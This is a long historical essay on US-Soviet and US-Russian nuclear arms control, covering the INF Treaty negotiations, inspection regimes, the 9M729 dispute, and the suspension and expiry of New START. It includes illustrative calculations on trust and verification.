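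In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty by building the radar. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars. They also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 they let American congressmen and experts look inside the unfinished buildings, but continued to deny a violation. Gorbachev's government agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, and the next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty.

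The accusation was correct, and the denial had lasted more than five years. Some American officials had also suspected that the radar was part of a secret nationwide missile defence. That is unlikely. Cameron reports that by October 1967 a Soviet scientific committee had judged such a defence infeasible and ended the project. The radar fits better with a fear of American attack, since it would have closed a gap in the coverage of missiles approaching from the north-east. Later Soviet accounts attributed the location to cost, because a lawful site in the far north would have been much harder to build on and supply.

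Satellites detected this violation years before the radar could have worked, which gave the United States time to protest and, if necessary, respond. Krasnoyarsk was good evidence that Moscow would break a treaty and lie about it, but also that it would have trouble hiding the kinds of activity that SALT restricted.

### Arms control as competition

A government that judged its rival perfectly might still bargain hard for a military advantage. The historian John Maurer distinguishes "cooperative arms controllers", who wanted to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation, from "competitive arms controllers", who wanted to preserve American leads in technology. SALT I partly suited the second group, because it capped launchers but not MIRVs. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work inspired many in the cooperative group, recognised that capping launchers while warheads multiplied made a first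 strike more tempting.

Cameron argues that Reagan continued the competitive approach in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which replaced SALT. In May 1982 Reagan proposed cutting missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels, with no more than half of them on land. By American estimates for 1980, about 79% of Soviet missile warheads were on land and only 32% of American ones, so the land limit would have forced the Soviet Union to rebuild its forces, while the United States already met it. The Soviet Union replied just as selectively, proposing to ban long-range cruise missiles and limit each side's new missile submarines, both areas of American strength.

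Domestic politics also shaped the proposal. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan in April that he needed something dramatic to "reverse the momentum of the peace movement" and to protect the defence budget in Congress. His private advice is evidence that the administration chose its language partly for effect. But Reagan privately told his National Security Council that month that fast land-based missiles were the main danger, because bombers took twelve hours to arrive and submarine missiles were inaccurate. He seems to have believed it, even though new American submarine missiles would soon be accurate too. It is hard to tell how much of the proposal was calculation, because an official who is sure of his country's peaceful intentions may honestly overlook the threat its weapons pose.

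Competition of this kind can still produce a treaty, because a government that expects to gain from one has a reason to finish negotiating it. The talks produced START I in 1991. In Cameron's view, the treaty cut the Soviet missiles that Washington most feared and left the most advanced American weapons relatively unrestricted.

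## The INF Treaty, from "evil empire" to inspections

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. Less than five years earlier Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". This makes the treaty the hardest case for the view that hostile language prevents agreement, but it doesn't simply refute that view, because the talks broke down when the language was harshest and succeeded after it had softened.

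### The zero option

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, more accurate and carried three warheads. It could hit most West European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that Washington did not find the SS-20 especially threatening, because American long-range weapons already countered it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was more worried. In December 1979 NATO decided to try to negotiate limits while preparing to deploy 572 American missiles in five European countries. Of these, 108 would be Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and the rest slower cruise missiles.

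On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own. Under this "zero option", Moscow would give up weapons it already had in return for a promise not to deploy American ones in Europe. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes Thomas Graham, an official on the American delegation, as saying that the aim was to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed, and the deployments would go ahead." Other officials denied meaning the offer to fail, but they all connected it with antinuclear feeling. Reagan said that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".

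Graham and the officials who contradicted him may all have been describing their own colleagues accurately. According to Bohlen and colleagues, supporters of the zero option had several motives. Some wanted to win over the public and saw no point in compromising while NATO's missiles existed only on paper. Some thought that getting rid of the SS-20s would be the best possible result for NATO, and others seem to have liked the offer because Moscow could not accept it. Reagan liked its simplicity and the prospect of abolishing a whole class of nuclear weapons. He could therefore have made the offer sincerely even if some of his staff supported it to block an agreement.

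The Soviet reply was just as one-sided. It would have limited each side to 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1985, and 300 by 1990, with British and French weapons counted on the American side. This would have kept the United States from deploying any of its new missiles and forced it to withdraw aircraft. Vigil argues in *The Nuclear Arms Race in Europe* that conflicting definitions of nuclear equality kept the arms race going. Washington wanted equal limits for the two superpowers, while Moscow wanted its forces to equal those of everyone in NATO who could attack it. That disagreement didn't depend on an enemy image, since Soviet planners had good reason to count British missiles and American negotiators had good reason not to bargain away another country's weapons.

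The first attempt at a compromise came from Paul Nitze, the head of the American delegation, who had a very firm enemy image of the Soviet Union and had helped lead the campaign against SALT II. During a walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, in mid-1982, he suggested, without authority from Washington, a limit of 75 launchers each in Europe. The United States would have given up the Pershing II but could have had 300 warheads on cruise missiles there, against 225 Soviet warheads on SS-20s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense opposed the formula and Moscow did not support it, so it never reached the formal talks. Nitze sought a compromise because he thought NATO would struggle to stay united without some kind of agreement, not because he had come to trust the Soviet Union.

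### The speech and the walkout

Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech on 8 March 1983 to a meeting of evangelical Christians in Florida. He asked them to oppose a nuclear freeze and warned them against treating the two superpowers as equally to blame for the arms race. The speech framed the Soviet Union as an adversary for a domestic audience, though Reagan also seems to have believed what he said. Soviet language was hostile too. A National Security Council file at the Reagan Library lists what appear to be Soviet public themes on the missiles, including claims that the United States wanted superiority and a first-strike capability and had no interest in arms control.

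The speech did not stop either side from making offers. Early that year American negotiators had begun to move away from zero, proposing an interim limit of 450 warheads worldwide for each side. By autumn they had lowered the limit to 420. The Soviet Union offered to cut its warheads by 572 if the United States cancelled its deployment. In November, as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out, as Moscow had said it would. The deployment explains the timing of the walkout better than a speech made eight months earlier.

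That autumn was nevertheless dangerous. In November NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officers feared that it might be cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how far this fear reached into the leadership. The Pershing II could have caused alarm even without Reagan's language. The Soviets said its range was about 2,400 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow, while the Americans put it at no more than 1,800. If the Soviet figure was right, the missile could have struck the Soviet leadership with very little warning. But a planner unsure what the missile was for would probably have taken Reagan's speech as a reason to assume the worst.

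Moscow had another reason not to compromise before the missiles arrived. Hundreds of thousands of West Europeans were demonstrating against them, and if the Soviet government expected the protests to stop the deployment, it had little to gain by making concessions to stop it. Bohlen and colleagues think Moscow planned to rely on the protests. If so, the first round of talks failed largely because Moscow misjudged the resolve of NATO governments.

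### Moscow drops its conditions

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Over the next two and a half years, the Soviets moved most of the way to Reagan's original offer.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1982 | No missiles anywhere | Equal ceilings in Europe, counting aircraft and British and French forces |
| Autumn 1983 | 420 warheads each worldwide | 572 fewer Soviet warheads if the United States deploys nothing |
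| October 1985 | Zero, or the lowest possible equal number | 243 SS-20s in Europe, with British and French forces no longer counted |
| October 1986 to March 1987 | None in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, with zero still preferred | None in Europe, but some kept in Asia |
| July 1987 | No missiles anywhere | No missiles anywhere |

At his meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to remove the missiles from Europe but still wanted to keep some in Asia. Japan objected, and the Americans pointed out that the Soviet Union could quickly move mobile missiles back west. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the Asian missiles too. The Soviet side also proposed banning missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and eventually agreed to include the SS-23, which it had long insisted could not fly 500 kilometres. West Germany promised to scrap its own 72 shorter-range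 launchers in parallel, because its government did not want to be the only one in NATO left with such missiles.

Soviet acceptance of the zero option was awkward for those in the West who had counted on a refusal. Some members of the administration now opposed the proposal, and some analysts feared that removing the missiles would weaken the link between Europe's defence and American nuclear forces. Reagan overruled opponents in his government and defended the treaty against outside critics.

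In 1955 Washington placed a reservation on its own terms after Moscow accepted them, but Reagan kept his offer open. He had wanted the outcome he proposed, and NATO governments had defended the zero option to their voters for six years. A demand that some officials expect the rival to refuse can still become a treaty if the rival changes its mind and someone with authority on the proposing side wants the result. If no one with authority wants it, the rival's acceptance may only show that the demand was never serious.

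### Inspecting the missile bases

American satellites had monitored the SALT limits on silos and submarines, but the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller and moved on trucks. The Reagan administration therefore insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union.

- Each side declared how many missiles and launchers it had at each base or other facility.
- Inspectors made baseline visits to check these declarations, and later watched the other side destroy its missiles.
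- Inspectors could make further visits, some of them at short notice, to see whether banned missiles remained or had returned.
- Each side could permanently monitor the fences and exits of one missile plant in the other country.

The last measure dealt with a problem that emerged only in the final weeks of the talks. The first stage of the banned SS-20 was practically identical to that of the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed, and the same plant at Votkinsk made both. Satellite images could not show which missile a stage was for, so the Soviet Union might have kept building SS-20s while claiming to build SS-25s. American inspectors stationed outside the plant could check what came out. The Soviet Union asked for a similar post and got one at a plant in Magna, Utah, although Bohlen and colleagues say no comparable problem existed there. The Utah post gave Soviet inspectors little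 useful information, but it made the terms look equal.

A ban on the whole class also made verification easier than a limit would have. If each side had been allowed 100 missiles on trucks, a satellite photograph of one would not have shown a violation, because it could have been one of the permitted 100. Under a complete ban, a single confirmed SS-20 would have been a violation. Cheating would also have brought limited military benefit, because both countries kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

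Both superpowers had some of their missiles in allied countries, so they needed those countries' consent to inspections. Three days after the signing, the United States concluded an agreement with the five NATO countries that hosted its missiles, and the Soviet Union soon made a similar one with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Inspections began in July 1988. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692. Inspections continued until 2001, and a joint commission dealt with complaints about compliance.

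### When Washington might have to admit inspectors

During the talks, some Americans called for inspections "anywhere, anytime". Bohlen and colleagues write that the United States came up against its own legal and political limits on intrusive inspection, and that some officials disliked the idea of applying the measures to American missiles. They also describe a Soviet side that said it supported verification but offered few concrete ideas and often tried to weaken American proposals. It accepted the main American terms once it had secured the removal of the American missiles. Their account only partly supports the familiar story that Moscow accepted the demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections and Washington then backed away from it. William Burns, one of the four authors, had served on the American delegation and may have remembered Soviet resistance more clearly than Soviet concessions.

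Three months before the signing, American officials were still arguing about how much inspection to demand. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) opens with a meeting in a Miami hotel room on 10 September 1987, where Reagan's advisers asked him to settle the question. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Five months later, discussing a possible further treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh how intrusive they wanted inspections to be against the effect on American security. Maynard Glitman, who led the delegation from 1985, recalled in the oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (ADST, 2016) that he had difficulties with Washington as well as with Soviet officials.

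A government that expects its rival to refuse inspections can demand them without considering the drawbacks of being inspected itself. Once the rival might agree, the government faces the same trade-off between transparency and security that it had asked the rival to accept. American inspectors could search any Soviet factory only if Soviet inspectors could search any American one, including those of private companies doing secret work. Demands made in years when Moscow was sure to refuse are therefore poor evidence of how much inspection Washington thought it needed.

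Reagan described his approach with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and repeated it so often that Gorbachev teased him about it at the signing. The proverb let him be friendly to Gorbachev in public while assuring Americans that he was not relying on Gorbachev's word, although taken literally it contradicts itself, because a government that fully trusted its rival would not need inspectors. The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, over the objections of some conservatives. Bohlen and colleagues think the inspections secured the treaty's political support. Reagan's long record as a hawk probably also helped, by sparing him most of the ratification premium that Carter had faced.

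### The images held by Reagan's officials

Shimko, in *Images and Arms Control*, studied whether the officials with the most hostile images of the Soviet Union also took the hardest line on arms control. He examined Reagan, Shultz, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and two lower-ranking officials, Richard Perle at the Defense Department and Richard Burt at the State Department. He used content analysis, a systematic coding of what people say, to identify each man's beliefs about Soviet capabilities, motives, decision-making and attitudes towards the United States. He then compared these beliefs with the policies each man had supported on SALT II, the INF talks, START and Reagan's plan for missile defence, and found that the two corresponded.

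This is useful because it separates the parts of an enemy image. An official who thinks the Soviet Union is aggressive but weak might favour holding out for better terms, while one who thinks it is aggressive and strong might want to limit its weapons soon. But five people is a small sample, and apart from the president they came in pairs from two rival departments. Weinberger and Perle worked at Defense, which would have to fight any war, and Shultz and Burt at State, which conducted diplomacy. Their jobs might explain both their images and their policies. Images and policies also don't always match closely. Nitze's view of Soviet aims was as dark as almost anyone's, yet he risked his position to find a compromise.

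The officials' images also do little to explain why the treaty came in 1987. The United States had preferred zero intermediate-range missiles since 1981, and most of the later changes in position were Soviet. American images mattered more for whether Washington would believe those changes were real.

### Which Soviet gestures Washington believed

In *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral study at Boston College, Bowen (2021) examined nine occasions when the Soviet Union tried to reassure the United States about its intentions. He used archives to establish what Soviet leaders intended and what American policymakers concluded. By his count, the Americans judged five of the nine correctly.

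| Kind of signal | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | SALT I, SALT II | Offer of 10 May 1955 |
| Troop cuts | 1960, 1988 | 1956 |
| Easing of tension | Helsinki Accords, 1975 | Austrian State Treaty, 1955; Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 |

All nine signals required some sacrifice, so Bowen thinks that sacrifice alone can't explain why Americans believed some and not others. He argues that Americans looked for signs that Soviet leaders were risking their own political positions by acting against powerful groups at home, such as the military. A leader who does that will suffer personally if the gesture fails, rather than leaving the population to bear all the harm. On this theory, the Soviet state gave something up by withdrawing from Austria, but the withdrawal did not show Washington that any Soviet leader had put his job at risk.

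The pattern of errors could also be explained by policymakers having better information when they judged later signals. Three of the four errors come from 1955 and 1956, before American spy planes and satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. Bowen chose the nine cases to test his theory against others, so five out of nine does not measure how often American governments read their rival correctly.

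The INF Treaty is not one of the nine cases. The closest is Gorbachev's announcement of troop cuts in 1988, which the Americans read correctly. His INF concessions seem to meet Bowen's condition, since Bohlen and colleagues say they went against the inclinations of much of the Soviet elite. Yet Reagan's advisers were still divided over Soviet intentions in September 1987, after Gorbachev had made most of these concessions. Either the political risk he was running was hard to see from Washington, or it was not enough to settle their disagreement. Inspections allowed the United States to sign the treaty without settling it.

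### Does verification need trust?

In *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, a doctoral study at the University of Birmingham, Alecsandru (2020) argues that governments can agree on inspections only if they already trust each other to some extent. She contrasts this with the dominant American view during the Cold War, that verification replaces trust, so a government should demand more inspection the less it trusts its rival. She tests her argument on SALT II, SORT and New START, and criticizes arms control theorists, including Coe and Vaynman, for saying little about how decision-makers see each other.

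The INF talks are not among her cases, but she discusses earlier work in which Nicholas Wheeler and others traced the agreement on verification partly to Gorbachev's view of Reagan as trustworthy. She finds that account too static because it covers Gorbachev's trust in Reagan but not how Reagan's own behaviour built it.

The two ideas seem less opposed because each side feared something different. The Americans mainly feared that the Soviet Union would hide missiles, so their distrust made them demand inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had to admit those inspectors, feared they would spy. Gorbachev had to trust the United States not to use what inspectors saw to attack him, but he did not have to trust it to keep every promise. His nuclear forces gave him good reason for that narrow trust, whatever he thought of Reagan. This would help explain how the most distrustful demands in arms control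 up to that point could lead to an agreement.

However, showing that trust came first is difficult. Statesmen who have just signed a treaty tend to speak warmly of each other, and in their memoirs they may remember the negotiations as warmer than they were. A convincing test would need private evidence of trust dating from before the concessions that trust is supposed to explain.

### Doubt as an opening

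Vaynman, who had earlier worked with Coe on the model of inspection, argues nearly the opposite, that the INF Treaty did not need trust and that each side's doubts about the other probably made it possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign an agreement, and one that is sure its rival will cooperate can rely on an informal understanding. Closely monitored treaties suit governments that are unsure which to expect.

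A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, an arms race at 5, and disarming alone at 0. Inspections expose some of its secrets, which it counts as a loss of 1. If its rival cheats, inspections give it an 80% chance of finding out in time to rearm, so that it ends up in an arms race instead of disarming alone.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | No agreement | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
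|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 3.6 |

If the government sees a 90% chance that its rival will cheat, it does best with no agreement, and at 10% inspections aren't worthwhile. At 50%, an inspected treaty is the best choice. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a treaty can become worthwhile once an enemy image is less certain, even if it hasn't disappeared.

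Vaynman thinks that political change in a rival country often has this effect, because a new leader or public unrest makes old judgements less reliable even when nobody can tell whether the change is for the better. In her earlier dissertation of the same title, Vaynman (2014) traced how Gorbachev's arrival made American policymakers less sure of Soviet intentions, which gave both governments room to negotiate an intrusively monitored treaty. In a statistical study of agreements between adversaries since 1816, she also found that such agreements were more likely after leadership changes or unrest.

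Soviet leaders also had reason for doubt. In December 1986 Gorbachev's advisers noted that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home. His popularity was falling, his party had lost seats in Congress, and a scandal had broken over his administration's secret dealings with Iran. Vaynman suggests Soviet leaders must have wondered whether he was now ready to compromise, though she admits precise accounts of their thinking are scarce.

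One objection is that two earlier changes of Soviet leader during the dispute, from Brezhnev to Yuri Andropov in 1982 and from Andropov to Konstantin Chernenko in 1984, produced no treaty. Vaynman distinguishes Gorbachev's arrival from these successions, and she claims only that such changes make agreement more likely. But Gorbachev also gave up one Soviet condition after another, and Washington learned something about what he wanted from each concession. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of uncertainty about a new leader from the effect of seeing what he does. The argument in Miami is good evidence for Vaynman, because it shows that serious doubt remained after the concessions and that the officials responded by discussing inspections.

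### Why the talks succeeded after 1985

The administration chose the zero option partly to answer the antinuclear movement, and that offer later became the basis of the treaty. This was the protests' main influence on the treaty. The movement failed to stop the missiles from being deployed and had lost much of its strength before Moscow began to make concessions. In the short run, it may even have delayed agreement by giving Soviet leaders hope that they could prevent the deployment without giving anything up.

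American strength is a more plausible explanation for the treaty. Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that the Soviet Union would have given up its missiles if the United States had not deployed Pershing II and cruise missiles. Supporters of a one-sided American freeze had hoped that Moscow would reciprocate, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of Nitze's biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Their idea resembled Osgood's GRIT. Soviet conduct gave some reason to doubt it, since the Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s while NATO had no comparable missiles in Europe. But this was not a fair test of GRIT, because the United States had never announced its lack of missiles as a concession or invited a response. The American deployment alone also can't explain the treaty, since the missiles were arriving throughout 1984 and Chernenko's government still returned to the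 talks without offering to eliminate both sides' missiles.

Gorbachev's aims fill most of that gap. He wanted to reform the Soviet economy and thought he needed calmer relations with the West to do it. Destroying missiles the Soviet Union had already built would save little money directly, so economic need alone would not have led him to give up the SS-20s if he had still thought them useful. They had been useful mainly for intimidating Western Europe, which he was now trying to befriend, and Soviet long-range missiles could deter an attack without them. *For Matrimony or Alimony?* (2023), a study of the last stage of the talks, likewise emphasizes the balance of power, Reagan's personal diplomacy, and Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race so that he could reform the Soviet system.

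Personal contact came too late to have started the change. In October 1985, a month before he first met Reagan at Geneva, Gorbachev dropped his demand to count British and French weapons, and the Geneva meeting was not about the INF missiles. Contact may well have sped it up afterwards, since Gorbachev made his next large concession to Reagan in person at Reykjavik, and both leaders then put their authority behind a treaty.

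The change in Reagan's language is harder to explain. He gave a more conciliatory speech in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so he was not simply responding to a friendlier Soviet leader. He may have been worried by the events of the previous autumn, more confident now that the missiles were in place, or thinking of the election that November. The new tone probably made it easier for Gorbachev to defend concessions at home, but Reagan still wanted the terms he had announced in 1981. His verdict on the Soviet Union changed last. In Moscow in May 1988, nearly six months after signing the treaty, he told a reporter who asked about the evil empire that he had been talking about "another time, another era."

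## How the INF Treaty and New START ended

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Both governments signed these treaties when relations were improving but later had to carry them out when relations were bad. At that stage, an enemy image can affect how a government interprets doubtful evidence and whether it responds to a breach by negotiating or by leaving the treaty.

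### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, as its terms provided, so American officials had to rely on their own intelligence when they began to suspect that Russia was developing a banned missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration began raising the matter with Moscow in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied a violation. The two sides took their complaints to the treaty's joint commission in November 2016 but made no progress. They met there again in December 2017.

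The public could not judge the charge for most of this time. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists the details the United States said it had given Russia, including the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher. No American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 until November 2017. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Russia responded that it was complying with the treaty and would discuss the issue, but not under ultimatums.

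The tests were ambiguous. As The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains, the treaty let a country test a missile of banned range from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base the missile on the ground. American intelligence said that Russia first fired the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher, then over short distances from a mobile one. Either kind of test could be lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range if both used the same missile.

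By November 2018 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, had also said that Russia had produced and deployed the missile, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). The United States has never published the underlying intelligence, so outsiders cannot check it as Meselson's team checked the story of Sverdlovsk. But the charge was probably right, since NATO governments accepted it and Russia never gave another explanation for the tests that persuaded them.

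Russia made its own accusations about armed American drones, the target missiles the United States used to test its defences, and above all Aegis Ashore, an American missile-defence system in Romania and Poland. Russian officials said that its launchers could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the sites lacked the equipment to do so. Russia's concern had some basis, because the US Army later built a ground launcher for Tomahawks, called Typhon, from a variant of the naval launcher used in Aegis Ashore. This shows that the launcher can be adapted, but not that the United States had adapted it in Romania or Poland.

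President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty. He cited the Russian violation, but his administration also wanted to counter China, which was not bound by the treaty and had built up its forces. Some Russians had wanted to end the treaty for a similar reason. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* notes that critics in Moscow thought the treaty put a heavier burden on Russia, because other countries could target it with nuclear missiles of the banned ranges. Russian officers also still resented Gorbachev's decision to give up the SS-23. Both countries therefore had people who wanted to be free of the limits regardless of what they thought of the other side. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

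### Inspections neither side accepted

In January 2019 Russia showed a 9M729 launcher and missile canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away because looking at a missile's canister doesn't reveal how far the missile can fly. The United States wanted Russia to destroy the missiles and let others confirm it, but Russia refused.

After the INF Treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that NATO rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed such missiles. Washington had reportedly told its allies that Russia had four battalions of the 9M729. A mutual freeze would have left Russia with missiles and NATO with none, whoever had proposed it, so reactive devaluation is not needed to explain the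 rejection.

Putin made a better offer in October 2020, proposing to let inspectors confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russian inspectors could visit the Aegis Ashore sites. But the missile travels on trucks, so its absence from Kaliningrad would have revealed little about the rest of Russia, and the visits would not have established its range. By January 2022 the United States was willing to discuss limits on such missiles and transparency measures. Russia had attached its own proposals to much larger demands about NATO, and it invaded Ukraine the next month. The United States then withdrew from the talks.

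On 4 August 2025 Russia ended its moratorium, saying that the conditions for it had vanished. It pointed to exercises with Typhon launchers in the Philippines and Australia, and to a new American missile that had flown more than 499 kilometres in a 2021 test. In 2023 the US Navy had taken a related launcher, in a shipping container, to the Danish island of Bornholm, about 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad.

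These deployments only partly explain the Russian decision. A Tomahawk fired from the Philippines could not reach Russia, and the launcher there was more of a threat to China. Russia had also fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin announced three days before the moratorium ended that serial production had begun. So when Russia said it would now respond to American missiles, it was partly describing what it was already doing.

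### New START at work

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make eighteen inspections a year. They exchanged figures for their forces twice a year and notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, an American account from 2012, reports that both made all eighteen inspections in the first year.

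The two countries seem to have kept this up. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, or almost six notifications a day over twelve years, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Inspections had stopped in March 2020, just over nine years after the treaty took effect. Each side was allowed eighteen a year, which comes to 324 for both sides over nine years, so they had used practically every inspection they were entitled to.

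Inspections could show how many warheads sat on a missile, which satellites could not. When inspectors arrived at a base, they received a list giving the number on each deployed missile. They then picked one missile and counted its warheads. Each side could do this up to ten times a year. If a country had put extra warheads on one missile in twenty, ten random choices would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false entry. If it had done so on one in five, the chance would be 89%. The system was therefore much better at deterring large-scale cheating than at ruling out a small excess.

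This system kept working after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and throughout the dispute over the 9M729. American officials could believe that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty and still find it worthwhile to inspect Russian missiles under New START.

### From a pandemic to a suspension

The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, not enmity, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Russia responded by exempting all its sites, saying that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from visiting American sites. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports that the State Department denied this. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission four days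 before it was due to start, citing the state of relations with Washington, which suggests that the dispute went beyond visas.

Putin suspended Russian participation in New START on 21 February 2023. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine to modernise drones for attacks on Russian bases. "They keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities," he complained, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Russia suspends nuclear arms pact*. Khrushchev had described the same trade-off between transparency and security sixty years earlier, but it was sharper in 2023 because the United States, the other party to the treaty, was arming Ukraine against Russia.

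Putin's fear had some basis, since Western governments did want Russia's invasion of Ukraine to fail. But he spoke as though this meant they also wanted to destroy Russia's nuclear forces, which is a different aim. He may also have been using the treaty as leverage. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that his conditions for resuming it were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks. Neither condition would have reduced what inspectors could learn at a Russian missile base. His speech is therefore better evidence of how he framed the rivalry than of what he feared from inspectors.

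Russia stopped inspections, data exchanges and most notifications under New START, but said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue giving notice of missile launches. The United States stopped sharing its data in March 2023 and most of its notifications in June, but it also kept announcing launches under a 1988 agreement. Both governments gave up the measures that let a rival check compliance and kept one that reduces the risk of mistaking a test for an attack. A government can want that protection even, or perhaps especially, when it considers the other country an enemy.

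### One alarm, two conclusions

Without inspections, American officials could no longer tell whether Russia was within the warhead limit of 1,550. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549. Missiles move in and out of storage and submarines go in for maintenance, so ordinary changes could have put Russia over the limit for a few weeks. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit in 2024, but judged that it "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times.

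What a government makes of such evidence depends on what it believed before. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where the rival is complying. The alarm goes off. An observer who began 5% sure of cheating should now think its probability is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%.

For an observer who began 60% sure, it is

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 96%.

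Both have reasoned correctly from the same alarm. The first still thinks there is an even chance of an innocent explanation and has good reason to ask for one, while the second thinks an innocent explanation is very unlikely. If they make further checks, each independent and as reliable as the first, and find nothing wrong, their estimates change as follows.

| | Before the alarm | After the alarm | One clean check | Two clean checks | Three clean checks |
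|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting observer | 5% | 49% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Suspicious observer | 60% | 96% | 74% | 23% | 3% |

One check that finds no violation almost satisfies the trusting observer, but the suspicious one needs about three. Consultation can therefore work for both, but only if the accused state accepts repeated checks and the suspicious government stays in the treaty long enough to make them. It cannot work for an observer who assumes the other state is inherently acting in bad faith.

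The decision to leave also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let C be the harm from abandoning a treaty that the rival was keeping, and L the harm from staying in one that it was breaking. Leaving makes sense when the chance of cheating is above C ÷ (C + L). If C and L are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the trusting observer stays and the suspicious one leaves. But if the suspected cheating would do only a fiftieth as much harm as losing the treaty, the threshold rises to 98%, and even the suspicious observer should stay and complain.

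That is close to what happened over the warhead limit. The State Department called the possible excess a serious concern and raised it with Moscow, but did not find that it threatened American security. A few warheads above 1,550 would hardly have changed the balance. With the 9M729, Russia had built and deployed an entire type of missile that was banned. Obama's administration responded to the first evidence by consulting, while Trump's left the INF Treaty. Greater suspicion of Russia doesn't explain the difference well, since both administrations were already convinced of the violation. The stakes had changed more. Russia began deploying the missile in 2017, and American concern about China made the treaty seem less worth keeping. By 2018 Washington also no longer considered the evidence ambiguous, so an enemy image had less influence on how officials read it.

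### Talks since the expiry

In the autumn of 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance in other ways, such as by building up missile defences. Trump called the idea good but did not take it up. The offer did not restore inspections, so the United States would have had to rely on its own intelligence. The main American objection, though, was that the offer left out China, whose arsenal had passed 600 warheads. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that an arrangement that ignored China's build-up would leave the United States less safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

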